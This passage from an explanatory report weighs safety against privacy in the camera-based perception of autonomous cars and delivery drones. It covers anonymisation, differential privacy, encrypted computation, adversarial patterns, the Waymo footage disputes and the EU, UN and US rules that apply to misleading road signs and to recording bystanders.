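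A monitor could therefore brake gently on a doubtful alarm and use full force only when a second sensor confirms the hazard. If the hazard is real, however, each second of waiting at 50 km/h uses up 14 metres of the distance left for stopping. Uber's one-second delay before braking in Tempe shows the danger of such a rule.

An attacker may also trigger an attack detector on purpose. If a car stops whenever it detects an attack, a conspicuous pattern is enough to stop it, even if that pattern would never fool the driving network. The projected pattern in the stereo-camera tests triggered emergency braking within half a second, and a monitor designed to brake at any inconsistency could make that attack easier. Similarly, if a drone lands whenever it detects an attack, someone who wants to capture it could force it to land.

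Defence tests rarely measure false alarms. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri propose scoring defences on four criteria: whether they run in real time, adapt to new threats, produce interpretable results, and use few resources. The false-alarm rate is not a separate criterion, so a defence could score well on all four and still make a car brake unnecessarily several times an hour.

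## Protecting privacy, and what it costs in safety

A car has to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them, but it doesn't have to identify them or keep their pictures. Developers can therefore alter recordings, delete them early, limit what a network learns from each one, or hide the data from the computers that process it. Most of these measures reduce safety little while the car is driving, but they usually cause problems later, when a developer trains the next network or an investigator tries to explain a crash.

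### Blurred faces and synthetic ones

Anonymisation software finds and obscures faces and number plates in a recording before anyone labels the pictures or trains a network on them. Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026), in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data*, built such a system from large pretrained networks. One network finds people and vehicles, then searches an enlarged picture of each vehicle for plates and occupants. Another fits a 3D body model to each person to estimate which way the head is facing. The software fills plates with white and blurs any head that isn't turned away. An image generator can then paint a synthetic face over the blur, facing the same way.

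In results from November 2026, the system protected 97.8% of faces and 95.5% of license plates in PP4AV, a public set of 3,203 driving images. A face or plate counted as protected if the software covered at least 80% of the box around it. The closest competitor, UrbanAnonymizer, protected 82.1% of faces and 87.9% of plates.

The table compares blurring with synthetic faces on PP4AV. The privacy test matched each altered face against a gallery of the originals to see whether the person could still be identified. The usefulness test ran a network that locates joints and facial points on the altered pictures, and scored how closely the results agreed with those from the unaltered pictures.

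| | Blurring | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|
| Faces matched to their own original | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| Agreement on body and head points (out of 100) | 39.9 | 68.3 |
| Agreement on head points only | 11.7 | 54.2 |
| Median change in estimated head direction | 9.9° | 4.4° |
| Processing time per image | About 3 s | About 7 s |

Synthetic faces preserve much more of a person's pose, but they roughly double the small share of faces that can be matched. Looking natural doesn't guarantee privacy. When the team reproduced LDFA, an older generator, its output agreed more closely with the original pictures, but 78.5% of the faces could be matched.

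A single missed image can undo the protection of all the others. If misses were independent, a person seen in 30 images (three seconds of video at ten images a second) would be exposed in at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.978³⁰ ≈ 49%.

For a number plate, the figure would be 75%.

Real misses are correlated across images. Of the 80 faces the system missed, 58 were less than about 8 pixels wide and 12 belonged to people who were turned away. Someone far away in one image is usually still far away in the next, so the system repeatedly misses the same few people. In the extreme case, where it misses a person in every image or in none, the chance of exposure over 30 images is 2.2%, the same as for one image.

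Many of these misses also reveal little, because such small faces are hard to recognise. Seven misses remain among 3,597 faces after excluding tiny faces, people turned away and three labelling errors. At that rate, about 6% of people would be exposed at least once over 30 images if misses were independent. Buettner and colleagues plan to add tracking, which could let the software cover a face it missed in one image but found in the images before and after.

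Even perfect face blurring would leave the rest of the body visible. Rezaei, Sookhak and Patooghy point out that clothing is enough to track someone whose face is blurred (*Privacy-Preserving in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles Through Vision to Text Transformation*, 2025). Gait also remains visible, and in the FarSight tests it usually put the right person among the closest matches even when the face was hidden.

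### Training on altered pictures

Anonymisation doesn't directly affect the car's driving, because the car steers using the original images. The software takes 3 seconds per image, which is far too slow to anonymise images as the car drives. One graphics card would need 30 hours to process an hour of video from one camera recording ten images a second.

Blurring heads in training images protects privacy but can make a detector less safe. The detector may learn to treat the blur as a sign of a person, although the people it has to detect on the road aren't blurred. Blurring also removes evidence of where people are looking, which is why Uber keeps faces visible in its training recordings.

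In 2023, Hukkelås and Lindseth trained networks on anonymised pictures to measure how anonymisation affects performance. Blurring and masking reduced performance substantially, especially when they covered the whole body, whereas realistic synthetic faces had little effect. Developers can therefore hide faces with a modest loss in pedestrian detection. Hiding clothing and build as well causes a much larger loss, because pedestrian detectors rely on those features.

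### Short retention and text descriptions

A car can also process images on board and delete them almost immediately. For example, it might keep only the last 30 seconds of video and save them permanently only after an impact or hard braking. A car that drives ten hours a day and keeps all its video for 30 days stores 36,000 times as much.

Thirty seconds of recording before a crash would cover much of what an investigator needs. According to Waymo's published reply to an inquiry that covers school zones, the US road safety regulator asked for all video from 30 seconds before contact until the end of the crash. It also asked for reconstructions, over the same period, of the car's planned path and the movements the car predicted for other road users, so a car would have to save those data too.

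The weakness of this design is that it saves video only when something triggers it. An impact sensor would do so in a collision, but not when the car misses a pedestrian by ten centimetres. If the network never detected the pedestrian, the car wouldn't brake, so braking couldn't trigger the saving either, and the car would overwrite the video. Developers would lose a valuable training example and, if a sticker had hidden the pedestrian from the network, evidence of an attack.

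Another option is to replace images with text. Rezaei and colleagues designed a system for roadside cameras in which a network that handles images and text describes each scene. Further software refines the description over three rounds, and the system sends it to a data centre instead of the image. Compared with existing approaches, the descriptions used about 77% more distinct words and were about 50% denser in detail.

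Adding detail to a text description can make it less private. "A person is crossing" identifies nobody, but "a tall man in a yellow coat is pushing a twin pram" might identify someone. Text is also a poor basis for steering, which needs distances and speeds several times a second. It would suit traffic statistics better, although nobody could correct a wrong description once the image was gone.

### Differential privacy

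Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a trained network. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single record, and let M be the training method, which includes some randomness. The method is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained networks,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. (This ε has nothing to do with the pixel changes in earlier formulas.)

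The definition of differential privacy limits a membership inference attack's true-positive rate to at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of the training records. With an ε of 8, the formula gives 298%, so it sets no effective limit, although real attacks may still identify far fewer records than the formula allows.

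To achieve this, the developer changes each training step in two ways. Clipping shortens any record's gradient that is longer than a limit C, and random noise then hides what remains of each record's influence. The gradient used to update the network is

g = (1/B) · [Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σ · C · z],

where gᵢ is the gradient from record i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, B is the batch size, σ sets the amount of noise and z is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. If C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has a length of 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) is already short enough and stays the same.

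Suppose B is 1,000 and σ is 1. The noise in each value then has a standard deviation of 0.001, and a single image can change that value by at most 0.001. If 300 images each change the value by the maximum in the same direction, the total change is 0.3, which is far larger than the noise. If only one image does, the change is no larger than the typical noise. The network can therefore learn what pedestrians usually look like, but it struggles to learn from scenes that appear only once or twice, such as an overturned lorry or a person crawling across the road, which driving networks already handle worst.

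The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each image is a record with an ε of 1 and the same person appears in 30 images, the guarantee for that person weakens to an ε of 30, which is practically worthless. A developer can instead treat a whole drive as one record and clip its total influence, but the network learns less from each drive.

### Computing on encrypted data

A car that sends images to an outside computer can hide their contents from that computer. Islam and Zulkernine list two families of methods for this: homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, and secure multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold part of the data.

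A car can also split each pixel between two servers. Suppose a pixel's brightness is 7, and the car splits this into 12 and −5, sending one number to each server. Real systems draw the numbers at random from a huge range, so neither server can work out the brightness alone. If the network's weight is 3, the servers multiply their numbers by 3 and get 36 and −15, which add up to 21, the same as 3 × 7. Convolution consists of such multiplications and additions, so the servers can do it separately.

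The step that replaces negative values with zero is harder. If each server applied it only to its own number, they would get 12 and 0, which add up to 12 instead of 7. The servers have to exchange messages to get the right answer without revealing their numbers, and a deep network repeats this step in many layers.

The resulting delays are too long for driving. In 2022, a system called Cheetah took almost two and a half minutes to run the CNN ResNet-50 on one image over a long-distance connection. NeuJeans, a later system based on homomorphic encryption, reduced the time for a similar CNN to a few seconds, but a human driver might react in 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 42 metres in three seconds, twice the distance it needs to stop if its brakes respond within 0.3 seconds.

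Encryption is more practical for tasks that can wait, such as adding up training updates from many vehicles so that the server can read only the total. But hiding the individual updates creates a safety risk, because the server can't easily check whether one vehicle is sending poisoned updates to plant a backdoor.

### When robust networks leak more

Adversarial training can make membership inference easier. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. The best attack correctly distinguished training pictures from new ones 57.4% of the time on the ordinary network and 75.7% of the time on the adversarially trained one.

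The network learned to resist attacks on its training pictures much better than attacks on new ones. Under attack, it classified 96% of the training pictures correctly but only 47% of the new ones. Someone can therefore test whether a picture was in the training data by attacking it and checking whether the network remains confident in the right answer.

Song and colleagues found increased leakage with all six defences they tested, including three with mathematical guarantees. Gupta and Passerone conclude that the trade-off is broad, not specific to one defence. But all six defences change how the network is trained. ObjectSeeker instead runs an existing detector on partly hidden images, so the results for those six give no reason to expect ObjectSeeker to leak more about the training data.

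The 2019 figures also measure average accuracy, which is a poor guide to whether an attacker can confidently identify any one picture. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites later work by Hayes, who found that the leakage depends on the size of the changes used in training and on the number of training images. The paper also cites two 2021 studies that found aspects of differentially private training can make a network easier to fool, but Zhang and Bu showed in 2023 that a private network can also be robust.

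The evidence is more complicated for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs typical training images. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, attacked CNNs trained to recognise faces. They then used a separate network to check whether each reconstructed face looked like the right person. They scored the same reconstructions with an ordinary network and with an adversarially trained one.

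| Network under attack | Recognised by ordinary judge | Recognised by adversarially trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial training, smaller changes | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial training, larger changes | 43.0% | 90.1% |

Adversarial training protects privacy when measured with the ordinary judge, but weakens it when measured with the other. Smith and colleagues don't treat either result as the truth. They suspect the ordinary judge misses visible facial structure, because robust networks rely more on features people can see, such as the eyes and the outline of the face.

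They also found that some privacy defences had looked effective only because the standard attack was badly tuned. One defence, NegLS, had held reconstruction to 10.5%, but the figure rose to 69.2% when the team changed the attack's loss function and made its steps ten times larger. With the improved attacks and the adversarially trained judge, a network's robustness predicted its leakage fairly well, even for defences not used to fit the relationship. The one method that kept leakage near 6% in this test deliberately makes the network less robust, which makes it a poor choice for a car.

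These results matter for a network that recognises a car's owner, for example, but much less for a detector used for driving, which puts all pedestrians in one class.

### Crash footage in Phoenix

Deleting recordings can also destroy evidence. A dispute in Phoenix, Arizona, shows what police lose without video, although the problem there was access, not deletion. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) reports that 43 of the 88 Waymo crashes reported to local police between September 2020 and December 2024 were hit-and-runs. The hit-and-run rate per mile was 2.4 times that for other drivers in the county, though Waymo says it may report crashes more consistently.

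In several cases, officers asked Waymo for video and never received it. After a 2023 crash in Chandler, police made repeated requests before the case went inactive. Tempe police asked twice and suspended their investigation a month later. Waymo told the Focal that it generally requires a warrant or court order. The report doesn't say whether police obtained one in these cases.

The Focal is a small local outlet, and no stronger source appears to confirm the individual cases. But better-established reporting shows that Waymo's video can help police. A police spokesperson told Phoenix New Times that in an earlier hit-and-run investigation in Chandler, a Waymo car had filmed a vehicle matching the suspect's. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* reports that Los Angeles police published a Waymo recording to ask for help finding a driver who had hit a pedestrian.

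Video might not have solved all the Phoenix cases. In the 2023 Chandler crash, a passenger photographed the fleeing car's number plate and gave the picture to police, but they still didn't solve the case. It is also unclear whose interests the refusals protected. A former prosecutor suspected that Waymo wanted to limit its liability, and Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous vehicles at George Mason University, suggested that video could reveal cars braking for obstacles that aren't there, but neither offered evidence.

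The dispute is therefore weak evidence that privacy obstructs investigations. Under a warrant requirement, police can still obtain video of a particular crash without getting everything the cars record. Automatic deletion would be a more serious obstacle, because police couldn't recover deleted video even with a warrant.

### A car wrapped to avoid cameras

Some people protect their privacy by attacking the network. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen presented a pattern meant to stop surveillance software from detecting people and vehicles. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes how he and the video producer Donut Media wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in the pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose products read number plates.

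Swearingen's software generates a pattern, tests it against detectors and adjusts it whenever they still find the object. After about 31 million tests, he said, it had produced patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried. He also said that the drive past the Flock camera "proved it was effective", but the video of that test had not been released when TechSpot reported on it. The camera still records the car, so a person watching the video could find it.

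The pattern exploits the same weakness as the camouflage that hid a full-size Audi from driving networks in about half of cases. If a surveillance detector misses a car, the driver-assistance camera of the car behind might miss it too. Nobody appears to have tested this pattern on a driving system, and attacks often fail to transfer to commercial cars. Radar or LiDAR would probably still detect the Yaris, but some cars rely on cameras alone.

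The wrap also hides more than privacy requires, because it is meant to stop software from detecting the car at all, while the driver only wants to stop the camera from identifying it. The patterned umbrella that could help someone escape a stalker's drone has a similar drawback. If carmakers and drone makers improve safety by fixing the weakness these patterns exploit, surveillance companies can use the same methods, and the wrap and umbrella will stop working.

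### Whether the conflict can be designed away

One view is that safety and privacy fundamentally conflict. A network that detects people reliably, in any clothes and from any side, must respond to details that can also tell people apart. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that making a network harder to fool leads it to use features that make faces easier to reconstruct. Differential privacy reduces how much a network learns from rare scenes. Nobody can know in advance which seconds of video will matter after a crash.

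The opposing view is that most of the conflict comes from what companies do with the data after the car has used it. To avoid a pedestrian, a car needs to know where they are, how they are moving and perhaps where they are looking. Synthetic faces keep much of that information while hiding most identities. A second sensor or a mask-based defence can make a car safer without retraining its network on anyone's pictures. Larger training sets should also improve both privacy and safety, because the leakage Song and colleagues measured came from a network that was far more robust on its training pictures than on new ones.

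For stored recordings, the evidence favors the second view. Driving doesn't require a searchable archive of faces, and short retention, blurring and warrants each remove much of the risk with limited drawbacks.

The conflict is harder to avoid in training, especially for people who look or move unusually. Someone who uses a rare type of wheelchair may appear in only a few recordings, which a detector needs in order to learn to detect people in such wheelchairs. Blurring the person's face won't hide their identity from anyone who knows the wheelchair, and differential privacy may stop the network from learning the example. A developer could instead film many volunteers with such wheelchairs on a closed track. That would provide enough examples without relying on strangers who never agreed to be recorded, but the developer would have to pay for the filming and know in advance which kinds of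 people its recordings lack.

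## What law and engineering standards require

Regulators divide the risks from cars and drones among separate sets of rules. Cybersecurity rules cover tampering, safety rules cover mistakes by equipment that is working as designed, and data-protection law covers the recording of people. A sticker put on a road sign to mislead a car fits badly into this division, because the attack is deliberate but leaves the car itself untouched.

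### Whether a sticker is a cyberattack

The main binding rule on car cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from UNECE, the UN body whose vehicle rules the EU and many other countries apply. The regulation has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne.

The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". On a narrow reading, a sticker on a road sign is not such a threat, because the camera and computer still work as built. The regulation's list of threats doesn't mention road signs or neural networks. Its closest entry is a magnet used to distort the readings of a gearbox sensor. This entry supports a broader reading, because the magnet, like the sticker, changes only what a sensor measures. However, an attacker needs access to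 the car to use the magnet, which isn't true of the sticker.

Manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk". GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) reports that a workshop for the participating governments warned against treating the list as a checklist. A careful manufacturer would therefore assess the risk from stickers, but a manufacturer that ignored it could point out that the regulation never mentions stickers.

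The regulation covers tampering much more clearly. Its list includes altered software updates, stolen signing keys, and parts or software "engineered to enable an attack", which would describe a purchased network with a backdoor. It does not include poisoned training data. The regulation also covers theft of the owner's personal data, but it leaves privacy in general to other laws, so a car that recognises bystanders breaks none of its requirements.

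To win approval, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management, valid for at most three years. For each type of car, it also has to supply a risk assessment, a description of its protective measures and its test results. The approval authority then tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks rated high in the assessment. If the manufacturer rates sticker attacks as a low risk, the authority may never test one. After approval, the manufacturer has to report on new attacks at least once a year.

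Many manufacturers follow ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard, to meet these requirements. Under it, they rate each threat by the harm it could do and how feasible it is, which can depend on the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment an attacker needs. A manufacturer could cite the mostly failed attacks on four commercial cars to justify a low rating for stickers, but the tests of retroreflective patches would justify a higher one.

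### Whether it is a foreseeable condition

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a network missing a pedestrian in low sun. Manufacturers look for conditions that trigger these errors, for example a sign partly covered by mud, snow or stickers. They test the car under the conditions they know about and argue that the unknown ones are rare enough to accept. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats. If the security engineers also follow the narrow reading of Regulation 155, patterns designed to fool the network may go unanalysed.

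The rarity of a dangerous pattern in normal driving also gives little protection against an attacker, who can reproduce it deliberately. Suppose the pattern occurs by chance once in 100 million kilometres. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day would meet it about once in 500 days. If someone copied it onto a sign that 300 of those cars pass once a day, the fleet would meet it 300 times a day.

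ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar reasoning to AI in road vehicles. The manufacturer argues that the network's errors don't create an unreasonable risk, using evidence about the training data, the tests and the network's performance after sale. A sticker would count as an input that the network handles badly. Both ISO documents are voluntary, and neither covers privacy.

A binding EU regulation for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), requires manufacturers to control hazards from "false/missed detection", disturbances such as fog, and foreseeable misuse by other road users. On a plain reading, this includes a car that misses a stop sign because of a sticker, whoever put it there. The car has to handle only critical situations that are "reasonably foreseeable", but after nine years of published sticker attacks, a manufacturer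 would struggle to argue that one was unforeseeable. The regulation also compares the car's overall risk with that of a manually driven vehicle, so a sticker that human drivers would ignore counts against the automated car.

The manufacturer has to document which situations it tested, with the results and their uncertainty, and declare that the system is free of unreasonable risks. The car must record 17 kinds of event, such as emergency manoeuvres and collisions, with the time, position and software version. The required record doesn't include camera images, so it might show that a car failed to brake at a sign but not that the sign had a sticker on it.

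The rule applies to few cars so far. Manufacturers have relied on a scheme limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited registrations possible only for cars that park themselves, at up to 30 km/h.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum had approved a broader UN regulation in June. It covers driverless systems and those that let the driver look away from the road in at least some conditions. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers will have to show that a system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives governments six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before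 late January 2027.

The new regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety argument and monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers can address stickers under this approach, but the regulation prescribes no test for them. Draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would define a reportable cybersecurity incident as a threat to a safety-relevant control unit. A manufacturer might therefore not report a misleading sign as a cybersecurity incident, even if it had to report a resulting crash on safety grounds.

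Ordinary driver assistance falls under a different rule, UN Regulation 171. According to its text on EUR-Lex, such systems never replace the driver, who stays responsible for controlling the car. If a sticker on a sign keeps the speed limit from appearing on the dashboard, the driver is still legally responsible for reading the sign.

Manufacturers in the United States don't need government approval before they sell a car. They certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. In its 2022 cybersecurity guidance, NHTSA asks manufacturers to consider "road sign modification", which would include stickers, alongside LiDAR spoofing, camera blinding and inputs that cause false detections in machine learning. But the guidance is voluntary, and NHTSA would have to prove a safety defect before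 it could force a recall.

| Rule for cars | Status in December 2026 | Sticker on a sign | Tampered network | Network that identifies people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in the EU | Unclear | Covered | Left to privacy law |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | Depends on the manufacturer's analysis | Covered | Only if an attack exposes data |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Covered as a road condition, excluded as a cyberattack | Excluded | Not covered |
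| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Covered as a network error | Partly, through checks on data | Not covered |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding for driverless vehicles | Covered if foreseeable | Covered through Regulation 155 | Not covered |
| New UN regulation | Not yet in force | Depends on the safety argument | Covered through Regulation 155 where it applies | Not covered |
| NHTSA guidance | Voluntary | Named | Covered | Not covered |

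### Drones out of the pilot's sight

EU drone law sorts flights by risk. In the lowest-risk "open" category, the pilot needs no permission for each operation but has to keep the drone in sight and be able to take control. One exception is a drone that follows its pilot at up to 50 metres. The drones that crashed into patterned umbrellas were flying in this kind of mode, which gets the least official scrutiny because it falls in the open category. Product rules limit such a drone's weight, speed and height, but they don't require testing whether a pattern can mislead its tracker.

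Flights beyond the pilot's sight generally fall into the "specific" category, where the operator needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The standard assessment method is based on how many people a falling drone could hit and how well the operator can limit the danger, so it can cover a crash caused by a printed pattern without classifying the pattern as an attack. The operator also needs procedures for complying with data-protection law and measures against "unlawful interference and unauthorised access", which would include tampering with the software.

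EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has described the evidence it wants for machine learning in more detail than most car regulators have. In guidance from March 2024, it asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the training data represent them, test how stable the network's outputs are, and identify security threats specific to machine learning. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications along these lines. Both documents mainly cover software that assists people or works under their supervision, and a drone that avoids obstacles with nobody able to intervene is more autonomous than that.

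Part 107, the US rule for small commercial drones, normally requires the pilot or a network of observers to keep the drone in view. Most operators need an individual waiver to fly farther, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. These waivers don't cover carrying other people's goods for payment, so long-distance delivery companies have obtained air-carrier certificates instead.

A proposed rule, Part 108, would make such flights routine. Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule, but the White House was still reviewing it on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. A drone would then have less need to use a camera to spot every aircraft, but it would still have to avoid trees, wires and walls.

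Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that the proposal includes cybersecurity requirements. The US aviation authority usually describes cybersecurity risk as "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", which fits hacking a drone but not hanging a printed banner meant to fool its camera. Flights would also have to start from sites with controlled access, which would make it harder to tamper with a drone on the ground, but someone could still hang a banner where the drone delivers parcels.

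### The AI Act's exception for vehicles

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable protection against adversarial examples, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality. But to avoid two overlapping approval systems, Article 2 exempts AI safety components in cars and many drones from most of the act, including Article 15. Regulators must instead take the act's requirements into account when they write future vehicle and aviation rules. Until those rules change, the EU's most explicit requirement on adversarial examples doesn't apply directly to a car's pedestrian detector.

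The exception doesn't cover separate software that identifies people in a vehicle's recordings, because that software does nothing for safety. Since February 2025, the act has banned police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, including with drone cameras, except for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime.

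Searching stored footage is generally legal but classed as high-risk, so it is subject to requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

### Data protection for people in the street

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, applies to a recording if someone in it is identifiable, even if nobody has identified them. A company that films people needs a legal basis, has to tell them, and may keep the recording only as long as its purpose requires. Stricter rules apply once software uses someone's face or way of walking to identify them. An ordinary pedestrian detector doesn't do this, but a system that matches people across recordings may.

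The European data protection authorities' 2021 guidelines on connected vehicles recommend processing data inside the car where possible. They mainly cover drivers and passengers, and exclude dashcams and parking cameras that film public places because national laws differ. Bystanders therefore rely on the GDPR and on separate video guidelines. Under those guidelines, a company needs a stronger justification the longer it keeps footage, especially beyond 72 hours.

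The United States has no general federal equivalent. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The law lists faces, hands, eyes, fingerprints and voices, but not gait, which the FarSight tests showed can also identify people. Texas has a similar law that only the state's attorney general can enforce.

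State drone laws tend to focus on a flight's purpose. Texas prohibits capturing images of people or private land with the intent to conduct surveillance, with many exceptions. Florida has a comparable ban but exempts cargo deliveries that follow federal aviation rules. Under either law, a delivery drone could therefore record a garden that a neighbour may not film for surveillance.

### Enforcement so far

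Regulators have acted on vehicle recordings even when nobody misused them. In 2022, the data protection authority of Lower Saxony in Germany fined Volkswagen €1.1 million over a test car that had filmed traffic to help develop a driver-assistance system. The car had no signs telling other road users about the cameras, and Volkswagen had not assessed the privacy risks beforehand. The authority did not object to the research drives, so Volkswagen could have avoided the fine with better preparation.

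The Dutch data protection authority ended its investigation of Tesla's Sentry Mode in 2023 without a fine, after Tesla changed the software. Parked cars had been filming passers-by continuously and storing an hour of video. Tesla reduced the default storage to ten minutes and made the headlights flash during recording. The authority held the car's owner, not Tesla, legally responsible for the images.

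In 2021, France's data protection authority, CNIL, reprimanded the interior ministry for flying camera drones without a legal basis. The ministry had added software to blur people, but CNIL found this inadequate because the drones filmed and transmitted clear images before the software blurred them, and the police could turn the blurring off.

In the best-known US case, the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of selling drivers' precise location and driving data without proper consent. Its order, finalised in January 2026, bars the company from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. No regulator appears to have penalised a car or drone maker because an adversarial pattern fooled its network.

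### One delivery, two sets of rules

Suppose a delivery drone descends into a garden where a banner with repeating stripes hangs on a fence. The drone's stereo camera overestimates the distance to the fence, so the drone hits it and falls on someone. The company has also kept 90 days of delivery video to train its network.

In the EU, the aviation authority would check whether the operator had followed its authorisation and planned properly for the drone falling near people. The rule on unlawful interference would also be relevant if a neighbour had hung the banner to bring down the drone, but not if the banner was only decoration, even though the camera's error would be the same in both cases.

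Someone injured by a drone that was misled by stripes could seek compensation from the manufacturer. The EU's new product liability directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Under the directive, a manufacturer can't reduce its liability for a defective drone just because someone else's act contributed to the injury. The injured person would still have to prove that the drone was defective, and the published research on stereo cameras could help them do so.

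In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration would check whether the company had met the conditions of its certificate and exemptions. It could restrict further flights without deciding whether the banner was an attack. Compensation would depend mainly on state law.

Under the GDPR, the company could probably justify filming to avoid obstacles and keeping the crash recording as evidence. It would need a further justification for keeping 90 days of footage of other people's gardens as training data. Blurring the faces would make this easier to justify, but some people might still be identifiable.

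Illinois's biometric law would not stop the company from storing ordinary video. But if the company then scanned the faces of 400 passers-by without written consent, it could owe them $400,000 for negligence or $2 million for recklessness. It would have little chance of getting that consent from people who happened to be below the drone.
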